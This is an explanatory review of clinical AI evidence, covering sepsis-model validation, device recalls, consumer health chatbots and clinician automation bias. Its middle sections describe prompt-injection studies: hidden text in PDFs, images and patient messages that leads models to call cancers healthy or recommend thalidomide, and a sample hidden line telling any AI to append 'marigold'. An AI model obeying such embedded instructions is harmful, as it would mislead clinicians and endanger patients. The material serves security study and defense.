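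The confidence intervals still do not rule out a useful effect, and larger trials may settle the question. The English SAFER trial, which uses a handheld ECG, has more than 89,000 participants from 197 general practices, according to the NIHR Cambridge Biomedical Research Centre's *Cambridge-led study becomes largest randomised atrial fibrillation screening trial ever undertaken* (2025), and follow-up should finish in 2027. Heartline is more relevant to watches. *The Heartline Experience* describes how the study assigned Americans aged 65 or over, in a 3:1 ratio, to have an Apple Watch or go without one, to measure diagnosis, treatment and outcomes. It enrolled more than 34,000 people and was due to report in March 2026. In an interview published in November 2026, Uhe said there were still no data showing that more intensive rhythm monitoring reduces repeat strokes.

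### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals began using the Epic Sepsis Model widely before anyone outside Epic had published a large test of it. The company had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested its scores on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. This was an external validation, a test on patients and sites not used to develop the model.

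The Michigan researchers measured how well Epic's sepsis model ranked patients using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents, but they found 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a PPV of 12%.

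For every 100 hospital stays, the model would have flagged about 18 patients. Only two of them would have had sepsis, and the model would have missed four or five other patients who had it. Many of the correct alerts would have come too late to matter, because doctors were already treating the patient. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7%) who had not received timely antibiotics.

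Staff who see many false alerts may respond more slowly or stop responding, which is called alert fatigue. With a PPV of 12%, a nurse has to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if each patient triggers only one alert. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of alerts but miss even more patients. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *From data to decision*, recommend matching the response to the score when monitoring cancer patients for heart damage. A moderate score would prompt a symptom check and a blood test, and a high score would prompt an urgent heart scan. A false alert would then take less staff time, though someone would still have to respond to it.

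**Calibration.** The scores were also poorly calibrated, which is a separate fault from poor ranking. Suppose a model doubles everyone's true risk, so that patients with a 10% chance of sepsis score 20%. The patients' order and the AUC stay the same, but a hospital that investigates everyone who scores above 15% is actually investigating everyone with a true risk above 7.5%. A hospital can often correct this by rescaling the scores to match its past patients' outcomes. It has to do this again when its patients change, because a model calibrated where sepsis is common will overestimate the risk where sepsis is rare.

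**Distribution shift.** In spring 2020, covid-19 changed the mix of hospital patients within weeks. Many had fever and fast breathing without the bacterial infections that the sepsis model had mostly learned from. The software had not been altered, but so many of its alerts were spurious that Michigan's hospital switched them off that April.

Another problem was that the model's inputs included doctors' own actions, such as orders for antibiotics, which doctors usually place after suspecting an infection. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found an AUC of 0.62 for scores recorded before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they kept only the scores from before doctors had recognized the illness, the model did about as well as guessing. A retrospective test that includes later scores credits the model with detecting illness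 that doctors had already recognized.

A small randomized trial of the same model, however, found a benefit. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System* (Tarabichi and colleagues, 2022) studied 598 emergency patients at one US health system. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours when doctors and pharmacists could see the alerts, compared with 3.0 hours when they could not. Patients in the alert group also spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital. The trial was too small to outweigh the accuracy studies, but it shows that accuracy alone can't settle whether a tool is useful. A tool that ranks patients poorly may still help if the alert reaches someone who can act on it quickly.

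### Later hospital systems

Epic released a new version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own records before using it. Local training reduces the difference between the data used to develop the model and the data it sees in use, but it also means that each hospital's published results describe a somewhat different model.

Studies of other systems, varying in strength, have reported fewer deaths. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, a sepsis warning system, at five US hospitals. Among patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for how ill the patients were. Staff may have been quicker to confirm alerts about patients who were easier to diagnose and treat, and adjustment cannot fully rule this out. Boussina and colleagues (2024) studied 6,217 patients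 with sepsis, treated before or after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced a model called COMPOSER. Mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points, but other care may have improved over the same period. To address distribution shift, COMPOSER uses conformal prediction to identify patients unlike those in its training data and does not score them.

Randomized trials avoid both problems. Rossetti and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Surveillance System for Patient Deterioration*, randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use an early-warning score called CONCERN or to continue usual care. The score uses patterns in nurses' record-keeping that suggest a nurse is worried, such as extra checks at night. Across 60,893 hospital stays, the risk of death was 35.6% lower in units that used the score. Transfers to intensive care were more common in those units, as one would expect if staff were acting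 earlier. The effect on deaths is surprisingly large for a tool that only displays a score, so it needs confirmation elsewhere.

In a trial in Taiwan, Lin and colleagues (2024) used AI to analyze twelve-lead ECGs and alert doctors to patients at high risk of death. Among 15,965 patients, 3.6% of those whose doctors could receive alerts died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of those whose doctors could not. Monitoring can therefore save lives in some settings, though these patients were already in hospital, with staff close enough to act.

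An alert can be useful without machine learning. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi et al., 2024) tested an alert based on three bedside signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered mental state. In a randomized trial of 60,055 patients on 45 Saudi wards, the alert reduced deaths in hospital within 90 days by about 15%. A developer who claims a benefit from a complex model should compare that model with a simple rule like this one.

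Correct alerts can also fail to help. Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic Health Record Alerts for Acute Kidney Injury*, randomly assigned 6,030 patients with a sudden loss of kidney function to have their doctors alerted or not. The alerts relied on a standard blood test, so few were wrong. Overall, they made no difference to whether patients got worse, needed dialysis or died. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients died in the alert group and 8.6% in the group without alerts. The investigators could not explain the excess deaths, which may be partly due to chance. A study that measured only the alerts' accuracy would not have revealed them.

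### What each stage of validation can show

Developers and hospitals can test a monitoring tool in stages, each of which answers a question that the previous one left open.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | The developer runs the model on stored records from its own sites | Whether the model can tell patients with the condition from those without | Whether it works anywhere else |
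| External validation | Researchers run it on patients from other sites | Whether accuracy and calibration survive a change of patients and equipment | Whether it copes with live, incomplete data |
| Silent running | The model scores live patients, but staff can't see the results | How many alerts staff would get and whether the data arrive in time | How staff would respond |
| Prospective study | Staff use the tool while researchers record what happens | Whether it fits into daily work, and early signs of benefit or harm | Whether the tool caused any improvement |
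| Randomized trial | Chance decides which patients or wards get the tool | Whether it improves care or outcomes | Whether the benefit lasts as patients and software change |
| Monitoring after release | The hospital or manufacturer tracks accuracy and harm | Distribution shift, rare failures and the effects of updates | What would have happened without the tool |

The order matters because the early stages are cheap and safe. Running the tool silently at Michigan would have exposed the many false sepsis alerts before any nurse had to answer them. Silent running also lets a hospital set the alert threshold based on how many alerts its staff can handle.

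Few tools need to pass every stage before they go on sale. Hughes and colleagues explain that validation for regulators must show that a device is safe and reliable in the people it is meant for and does what its indications for use claim. It does not have to show that patients benefit, and a randomized trial is often unnecessary. A watch can therefore be cleared to detect atrial fibrillation while doctors still don't know whether using it prevents strokes. Osonuga and colleagues judge that the evidence is strongest for medical patches and implanted monitors, while research on consumer watches consists mostly of screening and feasibility studies.

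Reporting standards list what researchers should publish at each stage. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers studies that develop or validate prediction models, STARD-AI (2025) covers diagnostic accuracy studies, DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small, early studies in live use, and CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomized trials. The required details include who the patients were, how the researchers handled missing or unusable data, and which software version they tested. A study that follows its checklist can still find that the tool is useless, but without these details readers can't tell whether a 98% sensitivity came from cardioversion patients or from ordinary wearers.

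None of these stages, not even a randomized trial, includes an attacker unless someone adds one.

### Evidence, recalls and reported harm

Counts of the evidence behind authorized AI devices differ because researchers search in different places. *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (2024) examined 521 devices that the FDA had authorized. The researchers found no published clinical validation for 226 of them (43%). They classed the validation as retrospective for 144 devices and prospective for 148, and only 22 devices had been tested in a randomized trial. Lunde's later search linked a much smaller share of devices to a prospective study, probably largely because it counted only registered trials. The difference between the two counts therefore doesn't show that the evidence is getting worse.

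The FDA's public summaries of AI devices often omit information a hospital needs to judge distribution shift. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reviewed 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Nearly half of the summaries did not state the study design, and more than 95% included no demographic information about the patients. Manufacturers may have collected these data and shown them to the FDA, but a hospital would still have to ask the manufacturer whether a model has been tested on patients like its own.

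The same review found 489 reported adverse events involving 36 of the devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Manufacturers had recalled 40 devices a total of 113 times, mainly because of software problems. The low number of injuries is only mildly reassuring, because many failures go unreported. If the software misses a case of AF and the doctor does too, the doctor may never learn that anything went wrong.

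*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices and found 182 recalls, which affected 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and the most common cause was errors in diagnosis or measurement. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. This doesn't prove that testing would have prevented the recalls, since companies that skip clinical studies may also be less careful in other ways. But many of the faults appeared so soon after release that silent running or a prospective study might well have caught them.

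Problems beyond the model can also harm patients. *More than Algorithms* (Lyell et al., 2023) analyzed 266 safety events involving devices with machine learning. Only about 7% arose from how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely as the others to harm a patient.

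## Language models that interpret health data

A language-model assistant accepts almost any text, file or photograph and answers in prose. It can therefore go wrong in more ways than an early-warning score, which takes a fixed set of measurements and returns a number, and its mistakes are harder to count.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a consumer assistant that takes laboratory results and visit summaries from connected medical records, and movement, sleep and activity data from Apple Health. Users can ask how their cholesterol is changing, request a summary of recent blood tests before an appointment, or get advice on diet and exercise. OpenAI states that the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. But it also says that physicians helped shape "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", and deciding how soon someone needs care is triage.

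In January, ChatGPT kept health conversations in a separate space, and chats outside it could not use the files or memories inside. OpenAI launched a new version to US adults on July 23. According to eMarketer's *OpenAI's broader 'Health in ChatGPT' rollout tests consumer trust in AI*, it works inside the main ChatGPT and no longer has its own workspace. Users still control what they connect and when ChatGPT may use it, but their medical records are now less separate from whatever else they bring into their chats. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, but that figure doesn't show how many have connected their records.

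### Why a document can carry commands

A language model receives instructions and data together in one sequence of text, unlike a heart-rhythm classifier, whose input is a list of voltages and cannot contain commands. The sequence includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, any documents the software has fetched and sometimes wearable readings, such as a list of nightly heart rates. The model generates its reply from the whole sequence. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give their own instructions priority, but the training only produces a tendency to do so, which nothing in the software enforces.

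In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in a model's input and the model follows them. Unlike training on poisoned text, this doesn't change the model. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) lists invisible characters, blank space, file metadata and images among the places where the instructions can be hidden.

Suppose a family doctor's office sends a heart clinic a referral letter as a PDF. Someone has used white text on the white page to tell any AI that reads the letter to end its summary with the word "marigold". The clinic's software extracts the text without its color, so the model receives the hidden line in the same form as the rest of the letter. When a cardiologist asks for a summary, a model that treats the line as an instruction will end the summary with "marigold", while one that treats it as part of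 the letter will give her a normal summary, perhaps with a note about an odd sentence.

The cardiologist did nothing wrong, and the letter looks normal on her screen. The same method that added a harmless flower name could make the model leave out a drug allergy, with no odd word for anyone to notice. The attacker would only need a way to get a document into the patient's file, without access to the model or the hospital's network.

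### Injected instructions in medical advice and images

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested three small commercial models in 12 scenarios, each a six-step conversation between a patient and the model. At the third step, software added hidden text to the patient's message. In the milder scenarios, the text used the patient's details to promote red ginseng or an opioid. In the most dangerous ones, it cited invented research reviews and guidelines, for example to justify treating nausea in pregnancy with thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects.

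The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94%), compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave it in every attacked conversation. All six failed attacks were on Claude 3 Haiku, which refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. By the last step, after the patient had asked about safety, 75 of the 108 conversations still contained the unsafe advice.

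In October 2025, the researchers then tried the thalidomide scenario five times on each of three larger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug all five times, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet four times. None recommended it without the attack. Five attempts per model are too few to rank the models, but enough to show that size alone did not protect them.

This attack requires more access than the one on the referral letter. Lee and colleagues assumed that malicious code in the patient's browser, such as a compromised extension, changes messages before they leave the computer. Someone with that much control could also rewrite the answer on the screen, which would work against any model. Injection has the advantage that the model's answers to the patient's follow-up questions will also support the advice. The researchers argue that text hidden in health records would work similarly, but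 they did not test that.

Clusmann and colleagues tested hidden text in medical files. They asked four models to describe images of 18 confirmed cancers, including scans, endoscopy pictures and photographs of melanomas. The hidden text instructed the model to name the organ but say that it looked healthy. The researchers made 594 attacks, placing the instruction in the prompt, in the image itself or in the preceding image.

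| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The success rate is roughly the increase in missed cancers. The second column is worrying on its own because the researchers chose cancers that looked highly suspicious. Faint lettering worked about as well as bold lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core but much worse on the Claude models. An attacker therefore has to make the text hard for a doctor to see but legible to the model.

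Hospitals routinely receive images from outside, sometimes on a CD, so an attacker could alter one before it reaches the hospital's security. The researchers also tried telling the models to behave ethically and having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer. Only the ethical instruction to Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a significant difference, cutting the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%.

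*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 clips of surgical video, with tasks such as spotting bleeding or a surgical sponge. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, but its accuracy fell from 80% to 45% when the prompt contained misleading text and to 50% when the text stayed on screen throughout the video. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini-high fell from 65% to 21% and 24%, respectively. Text that appeared only near the start or end of a clip reduced accuracy less.

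Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably protect them from attack. In ten clips that showed bleeding, it raised Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

All the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the success rates may not hold for current ones. The experiments are also artificial. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classes the cancer-image study as unlike real use because it relies on intentional misrepresentation. This is an odd objection to a security test, since attackers misrepresent things on purpose, but the success rates don't measure how often anyone would attempt such an attack.

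### Invented details that models repeat

The misleading text in the surgical bleeding test was "No bleeding detected", a false statement that contained no command, yet it often outweighed what the video showed. Ordinary records also contain false statements, because people mistype, misremember and copy old errors into new entries.

In 2025, Omar and colleagues wrote fictional patient cases that each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test, and gave them to leading language models. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* reports that the models often repeated the invented term and confidently explained it. Without safeguards, this happened in up to 83% of cases, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). A one-line warning in the prompt reduced the rate considerably,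 but not to zero. The models probably make this error partly because terms in real clinical notes almost always refer to something real, so their training data contains few examples of questioning one.

High exam scores do not rule out this weakness. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models used superficial cues in multiple-choice questions about fictional medicine to outscore physicians.

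A much larger study used real hospital discharge notes, each with one false recommendation inserted, along with social media posts and simulated cases. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* reports that the study covered 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts. eMarketer's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios* appears to describe the same study, but it counts nine models and reports that they accepted the misinformation in 32% of the original prompts. One altered note told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk, and several models failed to flag this as unsafe.

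Rates like these count all errors equally. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, gave five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that does not exist. They graded each error in the answers by what a clinician relying on it might do, because an invented citation wastes time while an invented treatment protocol could injure someone.

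### How well assistants judge urgency

Most users will never encounter an attacker, so an assistant's accuracy in ordinary use matters more to them than its resistance to attack. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage means recommending more urgent care.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the assistant soon after its launch. The researchers wrote 60 short case descriptions and ran each in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

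In the cases with a single correct answer, it under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 emergency responses (51.6%). It over-triaged patients who could have stayed at home in 83 of 128 responses (64.8%), mostly by suggesting a routine appointment. It did better on cases of intermediate urgency, with 93% correct when the patient needed a doctor within weeks and 77% when the patient needed one within two days.

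The widely reported emergency figure rests on only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, each described with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In the asthma case with test results, ChatGPT Health identified slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of respiratory failure, then played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. None of its 128 responses in a separate set, covering stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, under-triaged the patient. Pooling the two sets would give an under-triage rate of 17%.

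Extra health data helped in some cases and did harm in others. For patients who could stay at home, adding test results cut over-triage from 95% to 34%. But in the case of a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, adding normal blood tests removed a banner with a crisis line. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case contained only his symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included the tests. Normal blood tests are no evidence that a person is safe from suicide. Across 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only four.

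In borderline cases, reassuring remarks from friends or family also affected the advice, which shifted in 13% of responses with such a remark and 3% without one. But only about half of all the shifts were toward less urgent care, and nearly all the advice given after a remark stayed within the acceptable range. The researchers found no significant effect of race or sex, but the study was too small to rule out an important one.

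OpenAI disputed the method. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study of ChatGPT Health was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company also told Medical Economics that it had built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it at the time.

An independent replication partly supports this reply. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran one version of each of the 60 cases through six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original prompt, the models chose an acceptable answer 82% of the time, close to the 80% that ChatGPT Health had scored on the same versions. The researchers then changed the wording of the cases and the answer format.

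| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage in the four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 50% |
| As a patient might write it | One of four letters | 21% |

Two language models converted the free-text answers into letters on a triage scale. The models under test typically told the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to check glucose and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the results were high or testing wasn't possible. The scale has nothing between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", so this advice often counted as under-triage. About 60% of all free-text answers made the next step depend on something the patient still had to find out.

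A physician on the team also doubted that the asthma patient needed an emergency department, although three physicians at Mount Sinai had used published guidelines to set emergency care as the correct answer. When the case gave only symptoms, most of the asthma responses in every format recommended less urgent care.

The answer format can change results in either direction. In an earlier experiment by the same team, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department for a different asthma case when it had to pick a letter, but recommended it all 25 times in free text. Both Claude models were right every time in both formats. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the models directly, not the ChatGPT Health product, which was unavailable in their region. Their results therefore can't show how the product performs, but they are a good reason not to quote 51.6% as the general error rate of AI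 triage.

In July 2026, for *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 questions about breathing problems and lung disease to three consumer chatbots through their public websites. The chatbots answered in free text rather than making a forced choice, and respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Fifty of the questions described emergencies, of which ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%.

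When the researchers asked every question a second time, the clinical content of the answers was consistent for 94%, 89% and 85% of the questions, respectively, so some users would have received different advice on another day. The chatbots had no access to medical records or wearable data and could not ask the patient anything before the physicians graded their answers, so a full conversation with connected records has yet to be tested.

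### Assistants that can order tests or change records

In all of these experiments, the worst outcome was bad text that a person would still have to read and act on. An assistant that can order tests or change records could act on its own output without that step. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes attacks on three GPT models using 1,200 patient notes. One aim was to make the models recommend a long list of unnecessary scans and other tests. A doctor can ignore such a list, but if the assistant could place orders, patients might undergo the scans.

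A false entry in a record could last longer than a bad answer. If the hidden line in the referral letter made an assistant add a drug to the patient's medication list, other software would later treat the entry as correct, and deleting the letter would not remove it. An assistant that can also send messages or open web pages could leak data, and Clusmann and colleagues list theft of private data as a known use of prompt injection. None of the experiments above gave a model this kind of access to a working hospital system, so they can't show how often such an attack would succeed.

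**Input separation** keeps outside documents apart from instructions. In the simplest version, the software puts labels around the letter and tells the model to treat everything inside them only as information. This may help, but the labels are part of the same text, so the model can still mistake the letter's contents for instructions. In a stricter version, the model that reads the letter can't take any action and may return only fixed fields, such as a drug name and a dose. Ordinary software checks these fields before passing them to a second model that can act. This blocks a command to order a scan, because there is no field for it, but a false dose can still be entered in the dose field. Neither version would stop the attack by Lee and colleagues, because the hidden text was inside the patient's own message.

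**Restricted permissions** limit the damage if a model is fooled. An assistant that summarizes referral letters only needs to read one patient's file. If the hospital's software blocks every other action, nothing written in a letter can override the block, because it is enforced outside the model. The summary can still be wrong. To get more help from the assistant, the hospital has to grant it more permissions, which an attacker who fools the model can also use.

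**Human confirmation** means the assistant prepares an order and a clinician approves it. Clusmann and colleagues recommend this for highly critical decisions. It works best if the screen shows the exact change and the document it came from, because an attacker may have shaped the assistant's explanation. It works less well when frequent requests make approval routine. Clinicians also sometimes accept wrong advice even when they have time to check it. People who use a consumer assistant at home often have no clinician to ask and may be unable to tell an invented guideline from a real one.

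## How clinicians use and misuse AI output

A clinician has to notice an AI output, weigh it against what she already knows about the patient, and then follow or override it. For example, a high sepsis score might sit unread on a ward screen for an hour, and the nurse who then sees it may find the patient sitting up and eating breakfast and decide to do nothing. Her decision spares him unnecessary antibiotics if he doesn't have sepsis, but if he does, he gets no benefit from the model's correct warning.

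### Measuring reliance

Clinicians over-rely on AI when they follow incorrect output, and under-rely on it when they override output that is right. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) describes appropriate reliance as avoiding both. Over-reliance often comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment.

Researchers measure clinicians' reliance on automated advice by giving them cases with known answers and controlling which cases come with wrong advice. *Automation bias in medicine* analyzed 9,000 ECG readings by doctors in specialist training. A third of the ECGs came with no automated diagnosis, a third with a single diagnosis that was wrong half the time, and a third with several diagnoses to choose from.

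Suppose a doctor checks 100 ECGs for AF with help from software that reads 80 of them correctly. She accepts 64 of the 80 correct readings and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. Her under-reliance, the share of correct readings she rejects, is 16 out of 80, or 20%. Her over-reliance, the share of wrong readings she accepts, is 8 out of 20, or 40%. She gets 76 ECGs right, fewer than the software alone. A colleague accepts 72 of the correct readings and none of the wrong ones, and gets 92 right. Both doctors agreed with the software 72 times, so the rate of agreement does not show which of them used it well.

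*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (2025) examined how often physicians changed the automated reports on 159,630 ECGs from routine care. A low rate of changes could mean that the software is usually right or that physicians seldom check it. Hospital records alone cannot show which is true, so someone has to reread the tracings without seeing the software's answer.

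### When the advice is wrong

In the best-known experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 US hospital clinicians read written cases of sudden respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI, and predictions from an ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points.

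The researchers also built deliberately biased models. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5), nearly four times as much as the ordinary model had raised it. On these figures, a model that misled clinicians in more than about one case in five would lower their accuracy overall.

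Experience partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

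Clinicians can also trust an AI too much when it raises no alert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users of automated systems act on wrong advice and overlook problems the system doesn't flag. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small, and its organizers had deliberately included many AI errors. But if the same happens on wards, an attacker who silences a monitor's alarm may also make staff less likely to notice the emergency themselves.

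Some of this has little to do with AI. In another experiment in the same review, physicians received identical wrong advice labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy about as much under either label.

More recent trials have used language models. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For one group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The course didn't fully protect them. It may have helped, but the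 trial can't show whether it did because every participant had taken it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of an older and smaller body of research, including studies of ECG reading and drug administration, in which wrong advice from decision support raised the likelihood of a wrong judgment by 26%. That effect is much smaller than the one in the mammogram result. The effect varies with the task, and people seem to defer more when an answer is hard to check, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* points out.

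*Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?* recounts a 2004 study in which physicians did not correct false automated ECG diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, and some of the patients received anticoagulants and antiarrhythmic drugs they did not need. Software has improved since then, but the article argues that this could make automation bias worse, because people check a reliable system less. The software would then make fewer errors, but clinicians would catch a smaller share of them.

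### When clinicians reject good advice

Under-reliance gets less attention, perhaps because the result looks like ordinary practice without AI. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* had five cardiologists check heart ultrasounds for a badly narrowed valve, with and without AI guidance. None consistently accepted the AI's recommendation, and those who accepted it more often tended to improve more. Two of the five became significantly more accurate. The group's area under the curve (AUC) rose from 0.865 to 0.883, which could be due to chance.

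*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to solve difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why the physicians who used the model scored so far below it. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked the model poor questions.

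Sánchez suggests that the benefit depends on how easily a clinician can check the output. In a randomized trial, software that marks suspicious spots on colonoscopy video raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. A doctor can check a marked spot by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis written in confident prose takes about as much thought as reaching one. Sánchez's explanation is still a hypothesis. If it holds, AI labels on ECGs should be safer than sepsis scores, because a trained reader can quickly check a label against the tracing, while a sepsis score of 8 comes with nothing that would confirm or refute it.

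### From written cases to real patients

Most of these experiments used vignettes, short written cases that contain all the information the clinician will get. With real patients, clinicians might over-rely on AI either less or more. On a ward, a doctor can examine the patient again, repeat a blood test or ask a colleague, and any of these might expose a wrong output. Doctors may also be more careful when their mistakes could harm someone, which was not possible in the experiments. But the experiments contained far more errors than most tools make in use, up to half of all cases, which gave participants more reason to be suspicious.

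An editorial published with the study by Jabbour and colleagues argued that time pressure would probably make automation bias worse, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. *Stuck on Suggestions*, however, cites some studies in which people depended more on automation when rushed and another in which they depended on it less.

A few studies have tested AI in conditions closer to practice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an assistant that listened to a simulated consultation and made suggestions while the physician was still asking questions. It also reported a sign of over-reliance, so the problem isn't confined to written cases.

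### Whether explanations solve the problem

If clinicians can't tell when a model is wrong, an obvious remedy is to show them the reasons for its output. Similarly, one factor in US rules on decision support is whether a professional can review the basis for the advice.

*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that are transparent by design, such as a small decision tree, from complex networks that need a separate explanation afterwards. Two methods are common for explaining complex networks. A saliency map colors the parts of an image or ECG that most influenced the output. Feature attribution gives each input a share of the score, so a sepsis alert might list fast breathing as the largest contributor and age as the next.

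Both are approximations. They describe what the model responded to, and a clinician still has to judge whether that was a good reason. Sánchez writes that small changes to the input can alter an explanation and that different methods can contradict each other about the same prediction. *From signal to bedside* (Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman, 2026) reports that Arends and colleagues evaluated 12 attribution methods and more than 1.5 million maps for ECG models and concluded that the methods had limited reliability. An attacker who can calculate a perturbation to change a model's output might be able to change the explanation too.

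Jabbour and colleagues tested saliency maps by showing half of their clinicians a heatmap on the X-ray with each prediction. For the biased models, the map highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of patients over 80. These models' predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 points with the maps and 11.3 points without them. The difference of 2.3 points could be chance, although the confidence interval (−2.7 to 7.2) does not rule out a useful effect. To benefit, a clinician had to understand that color on the bones meant the model was using the patient's age to diagnose pneumonia.

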